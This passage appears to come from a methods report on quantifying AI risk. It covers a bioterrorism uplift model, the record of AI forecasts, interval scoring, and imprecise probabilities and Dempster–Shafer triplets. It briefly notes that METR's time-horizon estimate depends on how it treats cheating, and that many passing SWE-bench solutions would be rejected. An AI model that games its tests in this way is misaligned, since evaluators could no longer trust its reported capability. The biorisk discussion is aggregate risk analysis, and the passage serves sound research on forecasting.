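The same kind of chain can start from a human uplift trial instead of a benchmark. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, estimated what a worrying trial result would imply for one narrow risk. The risk is that an individual or a group of up to five, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

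In a randomised trial, Righetti's hypothetical AI system adds 10 percentage points to the share of people with science and engineering bachelor's degrees who can make a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps people produce attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. The 2025 biology trial described earlier found no significant uplift, but the upper end of its interval would correspond to an increase of about 11 points. The comparison is loose because that trial tested novices on model tasks, but the trial didn't clearly rule out an effect of the size Righetti considers.

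The model multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would not be stopped, the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an attack starts an epidemic. Multiplying the result by the number of deaths gives the expected harm. Passing both tests raises the number of people who could do the work elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because the newly capable people are mostly less specialised and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try.

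Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. The table shows medians with 90% ranges, assuming no further safeguards.

| | Chance of an epidemic per year, baseline | With the hypothetical AI | Expected deaths per year, baseline | With the hypothetical AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
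| Reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The web page for GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents an increase from 0.1% to 0.6% as the author's conclusion, but in the full report that is the reviewers' median. The page also gives a figure of about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which matches neither row of the table, so the page may summarise a different draft. It is unclear which version is newer, but the full report is the better one to cite because its abstract and its table of inputs give the same increase, from 0.15% to about 1.0%.

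The ranges with and without AI overlap heavily, but this doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. Both calculations use the same chance that an attack starts an epidemic and the same number of deaths, so an error in either input would move both results together. The sevenfold increase depends instead on how many more people could make a virus and how likely they would be to try.

The reviewers' similar medians are somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers were assessing Righetti's analysis and may have stayed close to his figures. They also estimated the inputs to his model, so their agreement is little evidence that the model has the right structure. Their combined range uses the median answer at each percentile, which, like the averaged quantiles discussed earlier, leaves out much of the disagreement between reviewers.

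Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year and concludes that such a system would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. At the same value per death, the reviewers' increase of 6,000 would be worth only about $50 billion. But these are all differences between medians. If Righetti's distributions are roughly lognormal, his range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths implies a mean of around 60,000, and the increase in the mean would be worth more than $400 billion. A similar calculation puts the value of the reviewers' increase well above the $100 billion threshold too, so whether their estimate meets it depends on whether the median or the mean is used.

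## How often has the truth fallen inside such ranges?

Righetti's reviewers put the baseline chance of a bioterrorist epidemic between 0.01% and 1% a year. Nobody can check that range soon, because such epidemics are too rare to count. Forecasts of benchmark scores and trial results are easier to check because the results are known within a few years. Forecasters now have a small record on AI, but most of it concerns best estimates rather than ranges, and it includes both overestimates and underestimates.

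### Coverage and the interval score

The simplest test of a set of ranges is coverage, the share of them that contain the truth. A forecaster who gives 80% ranges for 100 questions should capture about 80 of the answers. Luck matters a lot when there are few questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 80% ranges for ten independent questions will still capture six or fewer of the answers about 12% of the time.

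Coverage also ignores width. Someone could give a range of zero to a billion on eight questions, an absurdly narrow range on the other two, and finish with coverage of exactly 80%. The interval score prevents this by adding the width of a range to a penalty for missing:

score = (U − L) + (2 / α) × (distance from the truth to the nearest bound, if the truth is outside)

L and U are the bounds, and α is the probability assigned to values outside them. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each unit by which the true value falls outside the range adds ten points to the score. Lower scores are better.

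Suppose two analysts each give an 80% range for a time horizon that turns out to be 16 hours. The first says 2 to 6 hours. That range is 4 hours wide and misses by 10 hours, so it scores 4 + 100 = 104. The second says 1 to 20 hours, which contains the truth and scores 19.

| 80% range | Score if the truth is 16 hours | Score if the truth is 5 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 6 hours | 104 | 4 |
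| 1 to 20 hours | 19 | 19 |

The first analyst would have won easily if the truth had been 5 hours, so one question is weak evidence of who is better. Over many such questions, with every miss as large as 10 hours, the narrow ranges would have the better average only if they missed less than 15% of the time.

With a penalty of ten points, analysts do best by reporting the range they actually believe. Raising the upper bound by an hour loses the analyst one point for certain but avoids losing about ten if the truth is higher still, so it is worth doing only if the analyst thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the truth lies above the bound. The best range therefore leaves a 10% chance that the truth lies above it and a 10% chance that it lies below, which is how most people read an 80% range.

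The score depends on the scale used. For quantities that grow by doubling, an analyst can apply the same formula to logarithms, so that a miss by a factor of two counts the same at 1 hour as at 100 hours. On the logarithmic scale the two ranges score 10.9 and 3.0, and the wide one still scores better, but by less.

### Benchmarks that overtook the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked for the best score that any AI system would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on problems from one calendar quarter, matching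 the forecast for 2030.

The gap looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A commenter on the Institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five, while the median forecast amounted to about two. The 95% Wilson interval for 5 out of 15 is 15% to 58%, which only just excludes the median forecast of 14%. The question also asked for the highest score by any model, and when many models attempt a short test, the highest score is partly luck. Forecasters should have allowed for that luck, but it makes the result weaker evidence that they misjudged the models' skill.

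In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any system would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. The experts' median implied that the record would double about every seven months. If it doubled every four months instead, it would reach the experts' median in about two weeks.

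These two examples probably make the panel look worse than it was. A forecast of the highest score by December can be shown to be too low as soon as a higher score appears, but it can't be shown to be too high until December has passed, so a mid-year check will find mostly underestimates.

Medians also can't show whether the ranges were well calibrated, since even a well-calibrated forecaster's median should be too low half the time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts contributed roughly equally to the total variation in forecasts. A range built only from the spread of the experts' medians would therefore leave out about half the variance. If the total variation described the uncertainty correctly and followed a bell curve, a supposed 80% range built this way would contain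 the truth only about 64% of the time.

The panel has given some full ranges that can soon be checked. For the value per employee of top AI companies in 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more, so $13 million to $21 million is a 50% range. A few dozen such ranges on varied questions would make a useful test.

### A range built on one trend

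In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 60% range ran from about 15 hours (20th percentile) to about 40 (80th percentile). A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

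She explained that she had relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, based on the trend from 2019 to 2025. Starting from 5 hours in January, that trend gives about 16 hours by December when calculated exactly. The faster trend since 2024 gives about 43 hours, and the trend within 2025 alone gives 54. Both of these are above the top of her range, although she says she took the trend since 2024 quite seriously at the time. Her range mostly reflected uncertainty around one trend, but much of the uncertainty was about which trend to use. She would have seen the problem if she had worked out the answer under each trend before choosing bounds, as in a logic tree.

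It may never be clear whether her original range contained the truth. METR's 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview is wider than her range, and its best estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is either below the range or above it, depending on how METR treats cheating. A range can be checked only if the forecaster names the measurement, the scoring rule and the date in advance.

### Four surprises from 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is better evidence about the edges of people's ranges, because the organisers reported how much probability forecasters had put on the outcomes that occurred. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The table shows the AI results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

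| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An outcome is above a forecaster's 80% range if the forecaster gave less than a 10% chance to a result at least that high. If the probabilities in the table are for results at least as good as the ones that occurred, three of the four outcomes were above the superforecasters' 80% ranges and one was above the experts'. The Olympiad result would have been outside even the superforecasters' 95% range.

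Forecasters in the same tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general, so a rule such as "double every forecast" would have improved their AI forecasts but made others worse.

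Two simple formulas, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual forecasters. The Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't clearly beat the trend formula.

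### Forecasts that were about right, or too fast

Forecasters who expected rapid progress have a different record. The AI Digest asked 421 people to predict how AI would develop during 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median predictions with the results.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
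| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

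The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but the largest miss was on Cybench, the benchmark most relevant to cyber attack. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores because those would attract scrutiny, so they were forecasting what developers would publish as well as what the models could do. On RE-Bench, some people predicted scores above 1.82, which is about the highest possible average. A quick check of the scoring limits would have caught this mistake.

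The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and all three levels rose. The average Brier score for these answers is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the group's accuracy. The answers also depended on OpenAI's decisions, and a developer may raise a level as a precaution.

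Progress in 2025 was slower than forecast in *AI 2027*, the scenario that allowed for faster-than-exponential growth. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The figure dates from February, before an update in July. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. Later events in the scenario may not be delayed in the same proportion, because they depend on AI speeding up AI research, which could start late and then move quickly, or not start at all.

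The 65% is itself an estimate with a range, because it depends on which measures are compared. A commentary on the AI Futures Project's blog gives reasons to adjust it up and down. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench Verified solutions that pass the automatic tests, so benchmark scores may exaggerate progress. But AI also seemed to speed developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. By the time of its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project had moved its forecasts slightly earlier and was somewhat more confident in them.

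The project's staff predicted progress that was too fast, but they were not bad forecasters. Eli reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that Thomas Larsen came 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey. Both did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected more progress than occurred. A panel drawn from one group will share that group's bias, so an analyst gets some protection by combining such forecasters with a more cautious panel, whose errors may partly cancel theirs.

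### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The errors in biology are especially relevant to dangerous capabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, experts and generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match a top-performing team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030. According to the Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model did it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

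The respondents misjudged current capabilities as well as future ones. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own expertise, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, already did better than the median virologist. It helps to measure the current score before forecasting how fast it will rise.

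The biology trial described earlier, in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without LLMs, produced the opposite surprise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would finish the three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
| --- | --- | --- |
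| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were furthest from the results, perhaps because people who know a technique well forget how hard it is to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

Specialists thus underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in a laboratory. A range for uplift based only on test scores would probably have been too high for mid-2025 models, and a range for test scores based on the trial might have been too low. The same structural uncertainty divided SaferAI's two groups over hacking puzzles, and a good record on one kind of question doesn't remove it from the other.

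After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted what would happen if someone repeated the trial in 2026. Their median for the LLM group was 7%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. That range is too narrow for the outcome itself. With 77 people in the group again, only a result of exactly five successes would fall within it, and even if the true success rate were 7%, that would happen only about 18% of the time. The forecasters had converged on a central value after seeing the same result and each other's answers, but their agreement did not reduce the chance variation in a small trial.

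### Why the record says little about rare harm

Most of these questions had answers within three years, but forecasts of catastrophes take far longer to check. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virology team. Ten years without such an epidemic would have a 97% chance if the true risk is 0.3% and an 86% chance if it is 1.5%, so they would barely favour the lower figure. Rejecting 1.5% at the usual 5% level would take about 200 years without such an epidemic, at constant risk, and by then the technology would have changed completely.

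So far, accuracy on questions that resolve sooner has not shown whose risk estimates to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks. Parry and colleagues scored their forecasters' quantiles on 12 questions and picked out the most accurate fifth. Before learning the trial's results, this group's median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. The middle half of the group's estimates still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

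Shared errors reduce the number of useful cases further. If the four AI outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' 2022 probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. It is far more likely that one mistake, underestimating the general rate of AI progress, affected every answer. By the formula for clustered test results, 20 questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 give about as much information as two independent ones.

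Safeguards make forecasts harder to check because they change what happens. The median expert in the 2025 study put the yearly epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With protections against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the figure fell to 0.4%. If governments and developers adopt both measures and no epidemic follows, the higher figure may look like a false alarm, but nobody will learn whether it was right for a world without them. Such a forecast can be checked only if the forecaster states which safeguards it assumes and someone records which ones were in force.

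People may not revise their estimates in the way their own conditional forecasts imply. In April 2025, AI met the condition for the 1.5% estimate. Parry and colleagues later asked their 77 forecasters how likely an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline. However, the two panels had different members and slightly different definitions, and some forecasters may have assumed that new safeguards would work. The first panel may also have attached too much importance to a test it expected AI to fail for years.

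## Is a single probability distribution the right form?

Most of the methods described so far produce a single probability distribution, even for events such as an engineered epidemic, with almost no record to check it against. Some philosophers and risk analysts think this form implies more knowledge than anyone has. They have proposed three alternatives: a range of probabilities with no weights inside it, separate measures of the evidence for and against, and probability bands that each span a factor of ten.

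### One distribution for all the uncertainty

The argument for a single distribution is that it can represent ignorance as well as other kinds of uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues call Bayesian methods, which treat probabilities as degrees of belief and update them as evidence arrives, the "natural framework for AI risk". A distribution also has a mean, which an analyst can multiply by a loss and compare with the cost of safeguards. But the simulation by Murray and colleagues varies only the numbers within one chosen model, so their claim that its distributions "fully reflect expert epistemic uncertainty" is too strong.

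A common objection is that a probability can't distinguish ignorance from knowledge. In an example from *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), someone who knows nothing about a die and gives each face a one in six chance has the same probabilities as someone who is sure the die is fair.

But these two people would react differently to new evidence. The analyst from the first section has a mean of 21% for system X's success rate. Suppose a colleague has the same mean but ten times as much evidence. If system X then succeeds on its next run, the analyst's mean rises to 27%, and the colleague's to only about 21.5%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls this resistance to change resiliency. A distribution over the success rate therefore records how much evidence the analyst has, although the mean alone does not.

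Choosing a distribution is harder when there is hardly any evidence. Suppose an analyst knows only that system X's success rate is between 5% and 40%, and treats every rate in that range as equally likely. The chance that the rate is below 10% is then 14%. A second analyst with the same information considers the average number of runs per success, which must be between 2.5 and 20, and treats every number in that range as equally likely. A rate below 10% means more than ten runs per success, and the second analyst gives that a 57% chance.

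Both analysts claim to know nothing except the bounds, yet their answers differ by a factor of four. If system X succeeded in three of 20 runs, their answers would still be 14% and 44%. With 30 successes in 200 runs, both answers would be below 5%. A single distribution works well if that much evidence is coming, but for rare catastrophes the starting assumption may determine the answer for decades.

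### A range of probabilities

The three sets of branch weights for system X gave means of 11.0%, 16.1% and 22.4%. An analyst who considers all three sets reasonable could report a probability of 11% to 22% instead of choosing one. This interval is an imprecise probability, which means that the values inside it have no weights, unlike those in the range of 5% to 40%, which comes from a single distribution with more weight near 15% than near 35%.

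In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), the statistician Peter Walley argued that when there is little evidence, probabilities should be imprecise to reflect that. The philosopher James Joyce likewise considers imprecision the proper response to unspecific evidence, and not just a concession to people's limited ability to calculate. He pictures the set of probabilities as a committee. Each member has one precise distribution that fits the evidence and updates it when new evidence arrives.

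Intervals are most convincing when they follow directly from what the analyst knows. Suppose tests show that system X completes each of two steps 70% of the time, but nobody has tested the steps together. The chance of completing both must be between 40% and 70%. With five such steps, the chance of completing all of them could be anywhere from 0% to 70%. The 17% calculated in the first section requires the extra assumption that the steps are independent, and any other single number would need some assumption too.

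Intervals can also explain choices that a single probability can't. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite. Both preferences make sense for someone who gives blue a probability between 0 and two-thirds and dislikes unknown odds.

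The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation that people suspect whoever offers the bet has an advantage. Cyber attackers look for a defender's weakest point, so a defender who uses ordinary probabilities may also have good reason to be wary of unknown odds.

Very wide intervals have a serious drawback: an analyst who starts from complete ignorance can never learn anything. Suppose the analyst's interval for the probability that system X is over a danger threshold is 0 to 100%. After a test result that is four times as likely if the system is over the threshold than if it is not, the interval is still 0 to 100%. If the interval started at 1% to 99%, five independent results of this kind would narrow it to between 91% and almost 100%. Walley accepted that complete ignorance is useless as a starting point in practice and recommended starting close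 to it instead.

Evidence can even widen an interval, an effect called dilation. Suppose someone knows whether system X is over the threshold. They write the true statement, "over the threshold" or "not over", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. They then paint over the original markings and toss the coin. Before the toss, the chance of heads is 50%. If the coin lands with "over the threshold" face up, it has landed heads if and only if system X is over. An analyst whose probability that system X is over was 0 to 100% must now give heads the same interval. The same would be true if "not over" had landed face up.

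The philosopher Roger White considers this a defect in the theory. Its defenders reply that the committee members have sensible reasons to move in different directions, because they began with different views about system X. Even if the defenders are right, the width of an interval is an unreliable measure of how much evidence the analyst has.

### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that nobody can make fully rational decisions with an interval. He imagines a person who cares only about money and puts the chance of rain at 10% to 80%. She knows in advance that she will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5.

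| | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 |

Her interval doesn't settle whether either bet is worth taking, so it seems reasonable to refuse each one. But if she refuses both, she gives up a certain $5. Someone with a single probability would always take at least one of them, because Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60% and Bet B if it is above 40%.

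She could avoid the loss by betting according to the midpoint of her interval, 45%. Elga objects that if she always did this, there would be no point in having an interval. Another solution is to require her to accept Bet B if she has refused Bet A. Elga replies that Bet B has the same consequences whether or not she was offered Bet A, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

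Elga later accepted that his argument does not refute one rule, which is to choose the option with the highest minimum expected value. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) explains that a person who follows this rule and looks ahead can see that if she refuses A, she will also refuse B and end up with nothing. If she accepts A, she will also accept B and gain $5, so she accepts both. However, the same rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, which would be awkward for anyone who tests AI systems.

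Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. They even defend rules that allow someone to refuse both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intervals could still accurately describe what a person believes even if every decision rule for intervals failed.

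That last reply doesn't help an analyst whose estimate has to guide a decision. Elga's bets also resemble a real problem for organisations. One department may reject a project that pays off only if a model is dangerous, while another rejects a project that pays off only if it is safe. If each department judges its own project by the worst case, the organisation could miss a gain that the two projects together would guarantee. Looking ahead solves the problem only if someone considers both projects together.

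### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes measuring the evidence for an outcome separately from the evidence against it. The brief, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses Dempster–Shafer theory. Lohn introduces the method with a six-sided die of which the observer has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

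Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Only one side definitely has a star, so the Belief that the next roll will be a star is 1/6. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome from 1. All three unseen sides might have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The difference between the two is ignorance. Lohn writes this as a triplet of certainty for (C), certainty against (N) and ignorance (I), here [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

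This approach suits evidence from a source that may be unreliable. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone of murder, the other 20% is not evidence of innocence, since an unreliable witness may still name the right person. The triplet is therefore [0.8, 0, 0.2]. The same reasoning applies to a test of an AI system when the testing software may have been faulty. If it was, a pass doesn't count as evidence either way.

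Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with the formula C / (C + N), which gives 1/3 for the die. The formula leaves out ignorance, which amounts to assuming that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones. A common alternative divides the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, which gives 5/12, or about 42%. Lohn's footnote to the formula compares ignorance to a starting probability of 0.5, but that comparison fits the even split better than it fits his formula.

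The choice between Lohn's formula and the even split matters more when there is more ignorance. For a triplet of [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], Lohn's formula gives 25% and the even split gives almost 50%. Lohn's formula is also very sensitive to small changes in such cases. If C rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the result rises to 40%. With complete ignorance, the formula is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

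### Two experts at 15% and 20%

To show how to combine triplets, Lohn uses two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If neither has any ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the parts on which they agree gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for a catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 against. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, which comes from multiplying each expert's certainty of a catastrophe by the other's certainty against it and adding the two results.

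Dempster's rule removes the conflict of 0.29 and divides what remains by 0.71, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

The results also depend on what the analyst does with the 85% and 80% that the experts did not assign to a catastrophe. Lohn considers counting both as ignorance, or keeping the original triplets but treating each expert as only 30% reliable.

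| Treatment of the experts' answers | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ignorance | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| No ignorance | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| The rest is all ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |

Both rules can mislead. Dempster's result of 0.042 is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats 15% and 20% as two independent pieces of evidence against a catastrophe, as if both experts had started at 50%. If both had instead started at 10% and raised their estimates because of separate evidence, as in the earlier pooling example, the combined probability should be 28%.

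Yager's rule can produce a conflict between experts who agree completely. If two experts both give [0.2, 0.8, 0], the rule produces a conflict of 0.32 and counts it as ignorance. With ten such experts combined at once, ignorance would be 0.89. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming. He recommends a form of logarithmic pooling when experts have studied the same evidence, as they often have in AI.

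### A 250-fold disagreement

Lohn suggests that imprecise terms may cause some of the disagreement about AI risk. His main example is a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. At the start, the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%, 250 times as high. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and the concerned group's was still about 167 times as high.

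Lohn shows that both groups could have had a Belief of 0.0005. The sceptics' triplet might have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which his formula converts to 0.1% and 25%. The groups would then agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. But the example depends on Lohn's formula. If the analyst instead splits the ignorance evenly, the same triplets become 25% and 50%, which is only a twofold gap.

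The study gives little reason to think that the groups used words differently. They could summarise each other's arguments well. They also expected different things to happen. The median year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Lohn himself infers from the groups' arguments that they would have had different levels of Belief.

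The wording of the question did matter in another way. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the gap between the groups therefore depends on the outcome and date in the question, and can be explained without triplets.

Lohn offers no evidence that experts can give well-calibrated triplets, and he accepts that triplets might be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. Triplets would also be hard to check. Events with a Belief of 0.2 and a Plausibility of 0.9 should presumably happen between 20% and 90% of the time, which almost any record would satisfy, and no record could contradict an expert who always answers [0, 0, 1].

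Lohn replies that the main reason to move away from probability is to think and communicate more clearly, not to be more accurate. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that something will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These are good questions, and experts can answer them without Dempster's or Yager's rule. OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" a critical capability amounts to saying that the Plausibility is above zero. To answer the first question, OpenAI would have had to describe the evidence as well.

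Plausibility could still mislead people who see it alone. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy. But any outcome that nobody has studied has a Plausibility near 1, even if there is no reason to expect it. Analysts should therefore always report Belief alongside Plausibility.

### Bands of a factor of ten

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends a simpler form for rare or unprecedented events. Assessors place likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. This is sensible for very uncertain judgements, because an expert may be able to say that a risk is closer to one in 1,000 than one in 100, but is unlikely to know whether it is 0.3% or 0.4%.

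The weakness of bands is at their edges. If the edges are at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, system X's range of 5% to 40% falls into two bands. The reviewers of Righetti's bioterrorism estimate thought AI would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%. That sixfold increase could leave the risk in the same band, while an increase from 0.9% to 1.1% would move it up a band.

Multiplying bands also widens the range quickly, as multiplying bounds did for attacks that use system X. If four bands each span a factor of ten, their product spans a factor of 10,000. Bands are therefore better for a first ranking of risks than for a calculation with many steps.

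### When the form changes the decision

Whether the form matters depends on the probability at which a safeguard becomes worth its cost. In the earlier example of a $500 million loss, that probability was 2% for safeguards costing $10 million, and it would be 20% for safeguards costing $100 million. The table compares invented estimates of the chance that a model is over the danger threshold. The triplet, [0.03, 0.40, 0.57], has a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 60%.

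| Estimate | $10 million safeguards | $100 million safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single probability of 15% | Add | Don't add |
| Interval of 3% to 60%, judged by its worst case | Add | Add |
| Interval of 3% to 60%, if any value in it can justify a choice | Add | Either |
| Triplet, with Lohn's formula (7%) | Add | Don't add |
| Triplet, with ignorance split evenly (31.5%) | Add | Add |
| Two tenfold bands, 1% to 100% | Unclear | Unclear |

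For the cheap safeguards, the first five rows lead to the same decision, so choosing between them changes only the description. Only the bands are too coarse to settle the decision, because 2% falls inside the lower band. For the expensive safeguards, the form and the rule for using it can reverse the decision. In that case, an analyst should show the decision-maker the whole interval and explain which rule leads to which choice.

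A single probability lets the developer calculate how much another test would be worth before it decides on safeguards. Suppose the analyst's estimate is 15%, and a further test would change it to either 60% or 3%. The 15% estimate then implies about a 21% chance that the test will raise it to 60%. Without the test, the developer would not add the $100 million safeguards, and its expected loss would be $75 million. With the test, it would add them only after the bad result, and its expected cost would fall to about $33 million. The test is worth up to the difference, $42 million. The developer couldn't calculate this from an interval of 3% to 60%, because the interval doesn't show how likely each result is.

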